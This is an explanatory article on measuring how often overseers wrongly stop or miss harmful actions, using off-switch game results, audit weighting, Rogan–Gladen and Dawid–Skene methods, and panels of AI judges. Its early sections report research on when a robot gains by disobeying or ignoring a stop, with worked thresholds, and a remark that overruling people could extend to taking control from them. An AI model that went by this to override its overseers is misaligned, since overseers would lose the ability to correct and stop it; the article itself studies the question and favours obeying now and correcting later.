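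The learner's assumed model of the overseer doesn't have to be perfect. In the simulations for *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), some of the simulated people underestimated how often their actions would go astray. The error in the inferred reward was small when the learner's model predicted people's choices nearly correctly, and grew as the predictions got worse. This result is reassuring only if the model is already roughly the right kind, since Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations predict every choice perfectly.

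### When a learner gains by ignoring a stop

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is relevant to whether a learner should carry on when it can tell that a stop is based on a mistake. The paper models a robot that doesn't know how much a person would value some action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person always decides correctly, proposing is never worse than the alternatives, because the person allows good actions and stops bad ones.

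A robot gains less from proposing an action first if the person who reviews it is overcautious. Suppose the person stops every bad action but also some good ones, and that a good action is worth 10 points, a bad one −10 and switching off 0. If the robot's probability q that the action is good is above one half, proposing it is better than acting at once only if the false-positive rate, the share of good actions the person stops, is below (1 − q)/q.

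| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a perfect overseer | False-positive rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 67% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 25% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1.0% |

The more confident the robot is, the fewer needless stops it takes to make asking the overseer worse than acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reached a similar result for people who make random errors, with most of the errors occurring when little is at stake. Their example of a very unreliable overseer is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have a big red off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of human error and any robot beliefs.

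An AI's incentive to defer also depends on what it and the person each know. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a person and an AI who may each see only part of the situation. An AI that sees everything the person sees has no incentive to defer, while one facing a fully informed and rational person can always defer. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the AI less willing to defer.

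Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives a series of orders in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). The robot can follow each order literally, or use them all to estimate what the person wants and act on that. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise it sometimes disobeys, and does better for the person by doing so. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by using its own judgement, though it also takes longer to learn what the person wants.

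### A wrong model of the overseer

The proof assumes that the robot has an accurate model of the person. If the model is wrong, the robot may ignore the stops it needs. Suppose a robot is 95% sure that an action is good, and its overseer stops 90% of bad actions and 1% of good ones. After a stop, the robot should raise its estimate of the chance that the action is bad from 5% to 83%. If it wrongly thinks the overseer stops 30% of good actions, it raises its estimate to only 14% and has reason to carry on.

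A robot could easily come to believe that its overseer is too cautious. If it fails to recognise some danger, it will see every correct stop for that danger as a false positive, and each one will make it more confident in that belief.

Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys less than it should if its model leaves out something the person cares about, and obeys more if the model includes irrelevant things. They therefore suggest giving robots richer models, so that they tend to err towards obedience. They also favour a method of estimating preferences that makes a robot follow a person's first order whenever some set of preferences would justify it. If such a robot would reject a first order, that is a sign that its model is missing something, and it should go back to obeying.

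Another reply is to keep the robot uncertain about what people want, since in the off-switch game that uncertainty gives it a reason to ask. But designers can't simply increase the uncertainty, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

Armstrong and Mindermann draw an uncomfortable conclusion from the case for disobedience. If a robot serves people better by overruling their mistakes, it might serve them better still by taking control away from them.

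### Obeying now and correcting later

During training, a learner has to respond to a stop immediately, but engineers can decide later what it should learn from the stop. The car can brake whenever the driver tells it to. Engineers can then ask the driver what they expected, replay the merge in a simulator, and keep, relabel or delete the training example. Orseau and Armstrong's safely interruptible learners also separate responding from learning, but they ignore every forced action, whereas this approach keeps the lessons from justified stops.

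The case for this arrangement is that obeying a needless stop usually does far less immediate harm than ignoring a necessary one, and that engineers can keep needless stops from harming the car's training without letting it overrule anyone.

The engineers still have to tell the driver's beliefs from the driver's wishes, and they may share the driver's misconception. But they have hours to decide instead of a second, they can ask questions, and a mistake in relabelling doesn't immediately put a car into a gap that is too small. If they use a program to relabel thousands of stops, a wrong model of the overseer could teach the car to dismiss real dangers, so people should check a sample of the changes before retraining.

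Obeying is sometimes dangerous. A sudden stop in the fast lane can cause a crash, and Milli and colleagues note that a car shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual driving. Designers can deal with many such cases in advance by deciding who can give a stop command and making the car slow down safely in response. The car then doesn't have to judge whether its overseer is mistaken each time it is told to stop.

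## Estimating overseer error from audited decisions

Engineers who want to correct for a cautious overseer first need to know how often the overseer is wrong. They can estimate this by taking separate random samples of the actions the overseer stopped and the actions the overseer let pass, then comparing each decision with a reference label. For stopped actions, the labels have to come from a simulator, from expert reviewers, or from letting a random subset of the actions the overseer would have stopped go ahead.

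### A worked audit

Suppose an overseer watches 1,000 actions, stops 60 and lets 940 pass. The engineers can label only 130 of these actions, so they choose 30 that were stopped and 100 that passed. They find that 24 of the 30 stopped actions were harmless and one of the 100 passed actions was harmful.

With inverse-probability weights, as in Stripe's check of its fraud filter, each audited stop counts as two actions and each audited pass as 9.4.

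| | Stopped | Let pass |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 60 | 940 |
| Audited | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless in the audit | 24 | 99 |
| Harmful in the audit | 6 | 1 |
| Estimated harmless overall | 48 | 930.6 |
| Estimated harmful overall | 12 | 9.4 |

The estimated false-positive rate is 48/(48 + 930.6), or 4.9%. The estimated *catch rate*, the share of harmful actions that the overseer stops, is 12/(12 + 9.4), or 56%.

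If the engineers forget the weights and just count the audited cases, they get a false-positive rate of 24/123, or 19.5%, and a catch rate of 6/7, or 86%. The overseer then looks four times as likely to stop a harmless action as it really is, and much better at catching harm than it is. Both estimates are too high because stops make up 6% of the actions but 23% of the audit.

Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. It occurs when doctors are more likely to check a patient's true condition after a positive test than after a negative one. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that the correction uses results from the patients doctors checked to estimate how many of the others were ill, separately for positive and negative tests. The weighting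 above does the same for stops and passes.

The bias can reverse a conclusion. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of a cancer scan for 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among biopsied patients alone, the scan detects 91% of cancers and clears 58% of healthy people. After correction, it detects 57% of cancers and clears 91% of healthy people.

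The correction assumes that cases are labeled at random within the stops and within the passes. If the engineers audit the 100 passes that drew the most complaints, they will probably find more harm than in a typical 100, and multiplying by 9.4 will overstate the total. De Groot and colleagues point out that nobody can test this assumption from the data. Engineers have an advantage over doctors because they can draw the sample themselves.

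### Auditing only the stops

Auditing only the stops doesn't give the false-positive rate, which also depends on how many harmless actions the overseer let pass. Stops are easier to audit because there are fewer of them and each is already logged, and in the example such an audit would correctly show that 80% of them were mistaken. But if the overseer had made the same 60 stops while watching only 200 actions, and the other 140 were all harmless, the false-positive rate would be 48/188, or 26%.

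Engineers who know the total number of actions can sometimes estimate the false-positive rate closely without labelling any passes. If none of the 940 passes was harmful, the false-positive rate is 4.9% and the catch rate is 100%. If 5% of them were harmful, the false-positive rate is 5.1% and the catch rate is 20%. Engineers can therefore learn a lot about excess caution from an audit of stops when harm is rare, but almost nothing about how much harm the overseer misses.

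### One missed case

The catch rate of 56% depends on a single harmful action among the 100 audited passes. If the engineers had found none, they would have estimated 100%, and if they had found two, 39%.

The exact 95% confidence interval for one case in 100 is about 0.03% to 5.4%, which means between almost no harmful passes and 51. With 12 harmful stops, the catch rate could be anywhere from 19% to 98%, and this range does not include uncertainty in the 12. The false-positive rate is known much more precisely, at roughly 3.8% to 5.6%.

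Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in medical screening. In their cancer example, having one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which doctors checked only 10%. They measured the test by its *AUC*, the probability that it gives a random ill person a higher score than a random healthy one. The true AUC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. They calculated that checking everyone in a study of only 100 people would be about as precise. Only 77% of the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

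More labels narrow the range, but slowly. If the engineers audited 500 passes and found five harmful ones, they would still estimate a catch rate of 56%, with a range of roughly 35% to 80%.

### Choosing where to spend labels

Engineers can also divide the actions into groups before sampling. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped language models' answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions by the models' stated confidence. The models were often overconfident, but this didn't bias the audit, because the team sampled at random within each group and weighted each group by its size. The stated confidence affected only how precise the estimate was.

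In simulated audits of GPT-5.5, which had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, dividing 200 labels equally among the groups gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Dividing them in proportion to each group's size reduced the error to 2.46 points. The best possible division gave 2.41, but it requires knowing in advance how much correctness varies within each group. Equal division did badly because it used many labels on small groups that hardly affected the total.

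It is worth sampling an overseer's suspicious passes somewhat more heavily than the rest. Suppose a suspicion score picks out 100 of the 940 passes, including eight of the nine harmful ones. If the engineers label 50 passes from this group and 50 from the rest, they should find about four misses, compared with about one if they labeled 100 passes at random, and the typical error in their estimate falls by nearly half. But they can't ignore the other 840 passes. Even if they find no harm in the 50 they label there, the 95% interval still allows for about 60 harmful passes in that group.

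### From the rate of stops to the rate of harm

Once engineers know an overseer's error rates, they can use its stops to estimate how often the learner does something harmful. Let q be the share of actions the overseer stops, p the share that are harmful, c the catch rate and f the false-positive rate. The overseer stops a share c of the harmful actions and a share f of the harmless ones, so

q = cp + f(1 − p), and therefore p = (q − f)/(c − f).

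This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. Their paper *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. In the example, the overseer stopped 6% of actions although only about 2.1% were harmful. If it stops 9% the following month and its error rates haven't changed, the harmful share has risen to (9 − 4.9)/(56 − 4.9), or about 8%. But if a more nervous overseer has taken over, the stop rate could have risen without any change in the learner.

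The correction becomes unreliable when the overseer is barely better than chance. The denominator, c − f, equals the 1 − α − β that weakened the average penalty from a stop. In the example it is about 51 percentage points, so an error of one point in the stop rate moves the estimate by about two points. If the overseer stopped 8% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, the same error would move the estimate by 33 points. If the two rates were equal, the formula would divide by zero.

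Sometimes the estimate is impossible. In the example, a stop rate of 4% would give a harmful share of about −2%. According to the calculator page for Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, results below zero or above one don't fit the assumed error rates. The mismatch may arise because the overseer has changed or because the sample is small.

*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco et al., 2026) applies the correction to a different kind of overseer, a program that looks for wrong reference answers in tests for comparing AI systems that turn plain-English questions into database queries. A flag from the program corresponds to a stop, and a wrong reference answer to a harmful action. The program flagged 656 (42.8%) of the 1,534 reference answers in one such test, BIRD.

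The team then checked a random 200 answers by hand. The program had flagged 91% of the wrong ones and 11% of the correct ones. The correction gives (42.8 − 11)/(91 − 11), or 40%. Using unrounded rates gives 39%, with a 95% interval of 33% to 45%.

The hand-checked answers alone gave an estimate of 34%, with an interval of roughly 27% to 41%. Running the program on all 1,534 answers raised the estimate but made it barely more precise, because the program's error rates came from the same 200 hand-checked answers.

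The program was also better at finding some kinds of mistakes than others. In a larger set of hand-checked answers, it caught 127 of 134 faulty queries but only four of seven errors that arose from inconsistent data. A correction based on a single catch rate can therefore be wrong when the mix of harmful actions changes.

### Adding machine labels

Human labels are expensive, so engineers may want a language model to label the rest of the log. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of human labels to correct a large number of machine ones. In its basic form, the estimate is

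average machine label over all cases + average of (human label − machine label) over the cases that have both.

For example, suppose a model labels every pass in a year's log and marks 3% of them as harmful. In a random sample of 1,000 of these passes, the model marks 3% as harmful and people mark 1%. The model's estimate is therefore two percentage points too high on average, and the corrected estimate for the full log is 1%.

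The correction removes the model's bias even when the model is inaccurate, but it makes the estimate more precise only if the model usually agrees with people. When 1% of passes are harmful, a model that disagrees with people about 2% of passes adds more noise than it removes. Precision is easier to improve for stops, because harmful and harmless cases are both common among them. If 80% of stops are mistaken and the model disagrees with people about 10% of stops, equally often in each direction, about 63 human labels combined with plenty of machine labels can give the same precision as 100 human labels alone. Unfortunately, the large uncertainty in the catch rate comes from the passes.

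Newer versions of the method rely less on the machine when it is less useful. But Choi and colleagues note that estimating how much to rely on it can add a lot of uncertainty when there are few human labels.

Their own experiment tested the Rogan–Gladen approach, with one language model judging whether another had answered correctly. Human labels served only to measure the judge's error rates. In the notation above, the variance of the resulting estimate is approximately

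[q(1 − q)/M + p²c(1 − c)/n₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/n₀] / (c − f)²,

where M is the number of machine judgements, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless cases with human labels. Extra machine judgements shrink only the first term, so they can't make up for poor knowledge of the judge's error rates.

The team had eight models judge one another's answers, which made 56 pairs. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed for a given precision in only six pairs, compared with labelling a random sample of answers directly. On a second test, which included images, it did so in none. These comparisons favoured the judges, since they assumed unlimited machine judgements and ignored the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to calibrate the judges. When the team added the cost of running the judge, the six pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold,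 which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairs.

A judge can be right most of the time and still be of little use. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers were right 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit. Since GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, a judge that approved everything would have been right almost as often. Similarly, an automatic monitor that hardly ever stops anything can have high accuracy if most of what it reviews is acceptable.

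### When the reference labels are wrong

All these calculations treat the reference labels as correct. Suppose instead that reviewers wrongly call 2% of harmless actions harmful. The 1,000 actions in the example include about 931 harmless passes, so the reviewers would add about 19 false misses to the nine real ones. The estimated catch rate would fall from 56% to about 32%. The false-positive rate would stay at 4.9%, because the reviewers would mislabel the same proportion of harmless actions among the stops as among the passes.

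Labelling more actions would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong answer. Choi and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula can correct for the reviewers' errors too, if engineers know how often reviewers call harmful actions harmful and how often they call harmless ones harmful. To measure those rates, engineers need a set of cases with more trustworthy labels, perhaps from several experts discussing each case. Without such a set, they can't determine the true rate from a single label per action unless they make further assumptions.

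Building such a set takes work even for questions with fairly clear answers. Two doctoral students labelled the 298 database queries behind *SALUS* and agreed on only 86% of them. Two professors settled the rest.

Errors that reviewers share with the overseer are harder to deal with. Suppose 20 of the 48 mistaken stops were for merges into 30-metre gaps, and the reviewers, like the driver, believe the car needs 40 metres. They will call those 20 stops correct. The overseer's apparent false-positive rate will fall to 2.9% and its apparent catch rate will rise to 77%, so its own misconception makes it look better on both measures. Choi and colleagues' method for calibrating a judge with imperfect human labels assumes that the judge and the labelers make mistakes independently, which is not true here.

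Another mistake is to use different standards for stops and passes. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a test for elbow fractures. Patients who tested positive were supposed to have an X-ray, and those who tested negative a follow-up phone call. The study treated the two checks as equivalent. Some patients who tested negative had X-rays anyway, and the results suggested that the test was less reliable at ruling out fractures than the study had reported. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each standard.

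An audit can overstate an overseer's catch rate if reviewers judge stops by risk and passes by outcome, an easy mistake because only a pass has a real outcome. Suppose ten merges each have a one-in-five chance of causing a crash, and the overseer stops five of them. Reviewers would count all five stopped merges as harmful because they were risky, but on average would count only one of the five passed merges, because only one would cause a crash. The catch rate would then appear to be 5/6, or 83%, even though the overseer stopped only half of ten equally risky merges.

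### Checking the correction too

Even a justified intervention can do harm. A driver who takes over to avoid a van may brake so hard that the lorry behind runs into the car. An audit that checks only whether the takeover was necessary would count it as a success.

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited AI systems by replaying 300 medical cases to them step by step, showing them only what doctors could have known at each point. A language model judge rated every decision for potential harm. Clinicians then rated a random sample of the replays. The team oversampled replays the judge had flagged and weighted the results to correct for this.

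The judge was much more cautious than the clinicians, rating 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe compared with their 23.5%. Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that the judge flagged about 43% of the decisions the clinicians didn't consider potentially unsafe, and about 72% of those they did.

To test corrections, the team went back to the first decision that the automated audit had marked as an error in a case and let the AI system continue from there several times, with different feedback. Clinicians rated 150 of these cases without knowing which feedback the system had received. For each continuation, they recorded whether the original error was gone at the next step and whether a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem appeared within two steps.

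| Feedback | Original error gone | New problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Not accepted; reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Correction with reasons | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Detailed corrections fixed far more errors than bare rejections did, but new problems also followed them more often (a difference of 10.5 points, 95% interval 1.9 to 19.1). Only 39.6% of the detailed corrections led to a defensible decision with the error fixed and no new problem. The clinicians thought just 9% of the corrections introduced a risk of their own. Chen and colleagues suspect that the AI systems often kept following a correction after new test results made it outdated.

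A bare rejection seemed to fix a quarter of errors, but nearly as many disappeared when nobody intervened. Engineers could assess a safety driver's takeovers the same way, by replaying each one in a simulator with and without the driver's actions.

The clinicians confirmed only 84 of the 150 supposed errors, so many of the corrections may have been false positives. But the clinicians also often disagreed with each other. In a separate exercise, ten of them rated the same 50 decisions, all of which the automated audit had marked as errors. Their agreement, on a similar scale, was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error, 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04, hardly better than chance, on whether it was clinically unacceptable.

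## Estimating overseer error without correct answers

When nobody can supply the reference labels an audit needs, engineers can still learn about overseers' mistakes by asking several overseers to judge the same actions. If three safety drivers watch a recording of a merge, and two would let it continue while the third would stop it, the third is usually more likely to be wrong. With enough recordings, engineers can use these disagreements to estimate each overseer's false-positive rate and catch rate.

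### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rate of each person who records a patient's details, even when nobody knows the true answers.

In their model, applied to overseers, a share p of actions are harmful. Each overseer stops a share c of the harmful actions and a share f of the harmless ones. The model also assumes that overseers make mistakes independently, given whether the action is harmful. For example, if one driver stops a harmless merge, the other drivers are no more likely to stop it.

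The estimation goes round in a loop, called *expectation–maximisation* or EM:

1. Guess which actions were harmful, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as correct and work out p and each overseer's c and f.
3. Use those rates to calculate the chance that each action was harmful.
4. Recalculate the rates, counting an action with a 74% chance of harm as 0.74 of a harmful action and 0.26 of a harmless one.
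5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 calculates the chance of harm from two products. The first is p multiplied by c for each overseer who stopped the action and by 1 − c for each who didn't. The second is (1 − p) multiplied by f for each overseer who stopped the action and by 1 − f for each who didn't. The chance of harm is the first product divided by the sum of the two.

Suppose overseers A, B and C judge 1,250 actions, of which 250 are harmful. A and B each catch 80% of the harmful actions and stop 10% of the harmless ones. C is more cautious, catching 90% of the harmful actions and stopping 30% of the harmless ones. The engineers don't know these rates or how many actions are harmful, and see only the first two columns of the table.

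| Who stopped the action | Number of actions | Chance of harm, first round | Chance of harm, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 147 | 99% | 98% |
| A and B | 23 | 80% | 70% |
| C and either A or B | 126 | 74% | 57% |
| A alone or B alone | 134 | 8% | 6% |
| C alone | 252 | 5% | 4% |
| Nobody | 568 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Majority vote underestimates the overseers' error rates at first, because each overseer's own vote helps decide what counts as correct. The loop gradually removes most of this effect.

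| Estimate | Majority vote | After one round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that are harmful | 23.7% | 22.6% | 20% |
| False-positive rate of A and of B | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10% |
| False-positive rate of C | 26.4% | 28.2% | 30% |

The final estimates are exactly right only because the example uses the average counts such overseers would produce, whereas real counts vary by chance. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", but *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) cautions that it is hard to say in general how good the solution will be. Engineers can guard against a bad solution by running the loop from several starting guesses.

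*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) applied the same model to three radiologists who had examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Under the model, the radiologists' estimated false-positive rates were 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0%, and they missed an estimated 24%, 36% and 25% of real cases. Estimates based on majority opinion gave lower miss rates of 15%, 25% and 16%.

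Only about 5% of the men seemed to have the condition, so the estimates of missed cases were very rough. The first radiologist's estimated miss rate of 24% had a standard error of 11 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 2% to 45%. An overseer's catch rate is similarly hard to estimate in an audit when harm is rare.

### How many overseers are enough

Three overseers can produce eight patterns of stops and passes. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so the data contain seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of harmful actions and two error rates for each overseer. In general, R overseers produce 2ᴿ − 1 independent numbers for 2R + 1 unknowns.

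| Overseers | Numbers in the data | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 3 |
| Two | 3 | 5 |
| Three | 7 | 7 |
| Four | 15 | 9 |
| Two, each working in two settings | 6 | 6 |

Suppose overseer A stops 100 of 1,000 actions, and overseer B stops 50 of those 100. A may have made 50 false stops, or B may have missed 50 harmful actions, and more data of the same kind won't show which. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid–Skene method with only two AI raters, but started its iterations from 400 cases that people had labelled.

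Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found another way to estimate error rates with only two tests. They applied both tests in two populations with different rates of disease. Each population supplies three numbers, and the resulting six match the six unknowns, which are the four error rates and the two rates of disease. The method works because nearly all positive results are false where the disease is very rare, so they reveal the false-positive rates. Negative results in a population where nearly everyone is sick similarly reveal how often each test misses the disease.

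Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The method estimated that 2.7% of the school group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group were infected, and that the first test missed 3.4% of infections and the second missed 3.1%. Earlier researchers had given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by laboratory culture, and found that the first test missed 3.0% of cases and the second missed 3.3%.

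A company could try this with two safety drivers on quiet roads and in heavy traffic. But the method requires each driver's error rates to be the same in both settings, and drivers may well misjudge more gaps in heavy traffic. McPherson and colleagues' participants gave many more false positives when the robots swerved at the last moment.

Even when all the assumptions hold, matching the number of unknowns isn't quite enough, because swapping the harmful and harmless labels gives a second solution that fits equally well. The 1,250 judgements above would also fit if 80% of the actions were harmful and A stopped 10% of those and 80% of the harmless ones. Engineers need outside knowledge to rule out the swapped solution. *SkillAggregation* (2024) starts the loop by assuming that every judge is right at least half the time. *BayesPath* (2026), which estimates how an AI model misreads tissue slides,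 uses a separate initial belief about each slide.

### When overseers share a misconception

The riskiest assumption is that overseers make their mistakes independently. Suppose a learner takes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful and 950 are harmless. The harmless actions include 100 merges into 30-metre gaps. Three overseers all believe that the car needs a 40-metre gap. Each stops 90% of the harmful actions, 90% of the 30-metre merges and 5% of the other harmless actions.

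The overseers stop the 30-metre merges in the same pattern as the harmful actions, so the model can't separate the two. It estimates that 15% of actions are harmful (the true figure is 5%) and that each overseer has a false-positive rate of 5% (the true rate is 13.9%). When all three overseers stop an action, the model gives a 99.9% probability that it was harmful, but only a third of those actions were.

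The estimates fit the data perfectly, so no statistical test can detect the problem. Adding a hundred more overseers with the same belief would only make the engineers more confident in the estimates.

Suppose only A and B have the misconception. C knows that 30 metres is enough, and so stops 90% of the harmful actions and only 5% of all the harmless ones. The model still fits perfectly, but it attributes the error to C, who is right.

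| | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
| True false-positive rate | 13.9% | 5% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| True catch rate | 90% | 90% |
| Estimated catch rate | 90% | 33% |

C appears to miss two thirds of all harm, so a manager who trusted these numbers might retrain or dismiss the best overseer on the team. Walter and Irwig warned that clinicians with similar training tend to misjudge the same patients, which can make an independent colleague look less skilled than the rest. The second of their three radiologists had the highest estimated error rates, but they noted that the other two might have made the same mistakes as each other.

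A fourth overseer who also knows the right distance would help. C and this overseer would agree with each other much more often than the model predicts, and four overseers leave six degrees of freedom for testing the model's fit. A bad fit wouldn't show which pair was right, though, and Walter and Irwig caution that the test may miss real dependence.

Overseers can also make the same mistakes without sharing a false belief, because some cases are hard for everyone. For example, they may all misjudge a merge in heavy rain, even though none of them has trouble with a clear road.

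### Panels of AI judges

Companies that use language models as overseers might hope to avoid shared mistakes by combining models from different developers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families. The models classified pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference label was the majority view of 100 people.

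If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

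The Dawid–Skene method did not solve the problem. Its labels were right 70.7% of the time on this task, compared with 72.0% for simple majority vote. On a second task, it did slightly better than majority vote (89.5% against 88.7%).

Some of the models' "errors" were probably reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be equivalent to between four and six independent ones, so people share mistakes too.

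More accurate models may be even less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better, for 400 pairs of answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

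Combining strong and weak models gave more independent information. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five smaller models raised this to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

Using different types of automated judges may not make their errors independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge and found that their errors were correlated.

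### How to expose a shared mistake

Engineers need some information that doesn't depend on what the overseers believe, and the best is what happens when an action goes ahead. In the example where all three overseers believe the figure is 40 metres, they all stop about 109 of the 1,000 actions. If the engineers let a random 20 of these continue in a simulator, about 13 should turn out to be harmless, whereas the model predicts almost none. The simulator must model gaps accurately for this test to work.

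Another approach is to plant cases with known answers among the ordinary ones. The engineers could include ten recordings of 30-metre merges that they have already shown to be safe on a test track. If the overseers' false-positive rate were 5%, as estimated, they would rarely stop more than one of the ten merges, but these overseers would stop about nine.

Planted cases reveal a mistake only if they include situations where overseers make it. Ten merges into enormous gaps would not reveal an error in the 40-metre rule, and engineers who have never doubted that rule are unlikely to plant 30-metre gaps. They should therefore also sample some cases at random from the learner's ordinary behaviour and find out the right answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure both how accurate judges are and which mistakes they share.

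Engineers can also recruit overseers with different training, such as a racing instructor or an engineer who has measured how sharply the car can turn. These overseers are mainly useful for showing what to test. If the racing instructor allows nearly every 30-metre merge and the safety drivers stop nearly all of them, the engineers know to test those merges on the track. Adding the instructor's votes to those of two safety drivers in the Dawid–Skene model would only make the instructor look careless, as with C.

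### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Teams often report how well their annotators agree with one another, usually as Cohen's kappa. This is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each stopped actions at their usual rate but without looking at them.

Kappa can change with the share of actions that are harmful, even if overseers' judgement stays the same. Suppose two independent overseers each catch 90% of harmful actions and stop 5% of harmless ones. Their kappa is about 0.72 if half of all actions are harmful, 0.56 if a tenth are and 0.13 if one in a hundred is. If a learner improved and its harmful actions became rarer, a company tracking kappa might conclude that its overseers were getting worse. Partly for this reason, Walter and Irwig preferred to estimate error rates directly where possible.

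A shared misconception can even raise kappa. In the 1,000-action example, overseers who knew the right merging distance would have a kappa of about 0.41. With the misconception, their kappa is 0.63, although their false-positive rate is nearly three times as high. They agree slightly less often, on 89% of actions instead of 90%. Kappa still rises because each overseer stops nearly twice as many actions, which lowers chance agreement from 83% to 71%.

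The rate at which overseers disagree sets a minimum for their average error rate. If two overseers disagree on 20% of actions, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. High agreement doesn't show that they are accurate, because two overseers who always agree could both be wrong about everything.

### Different errors on harmful and harmless actions

Majority vote does badly when annotators are much more likely to make one kind of mistake than the other. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) simulated 12 annotators deciding whether products belonged in a category. Five were experts, five were mediocre and two were wrong at least half the time. Half of the 1,500 products really belonged in the category, and each product got three, five or seven votes.

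Dawid–Skene recovered the true labels much better than majority vote did when the annotators more often missed products that belonged than accepted products that didn't.

| Votes per product | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79.4% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 84.1% | 95.0% |
| 7 | 86.8% | 97.5% |

Dawid–Skene's advantage over majority vote was 8.7 to 10.8 percentage points, compared with six to seven when each annotator was equally accurate on both kinds of product. Majority vote gives "yes" and "no" the same weight, while Dawid–Skene estimates that these annotators rarely say "yes" by mistake and gives that answer more weight. Because half of the products belonged, the same result would hold for overcautious annotators with the two labels swapped.

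The simulated annotators made their errors independently, as the model assumes. The errors of Kohli's real judges were not independent, and the method's advantage there was small or negative. Part of the gain in the simulation also came from including bad annotators. When annotators judged both kinds of product equally accurately and none were usually wrong, Dawid–Skene was ahead by only 3.0 to 3.5 points.

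### Dropping inconsistent annotators

Some teams try to improve their labels by removing annotators who contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied 100 people who had rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for the same dangerous reactor instructions. The typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than a third of the similar pairs they rated.

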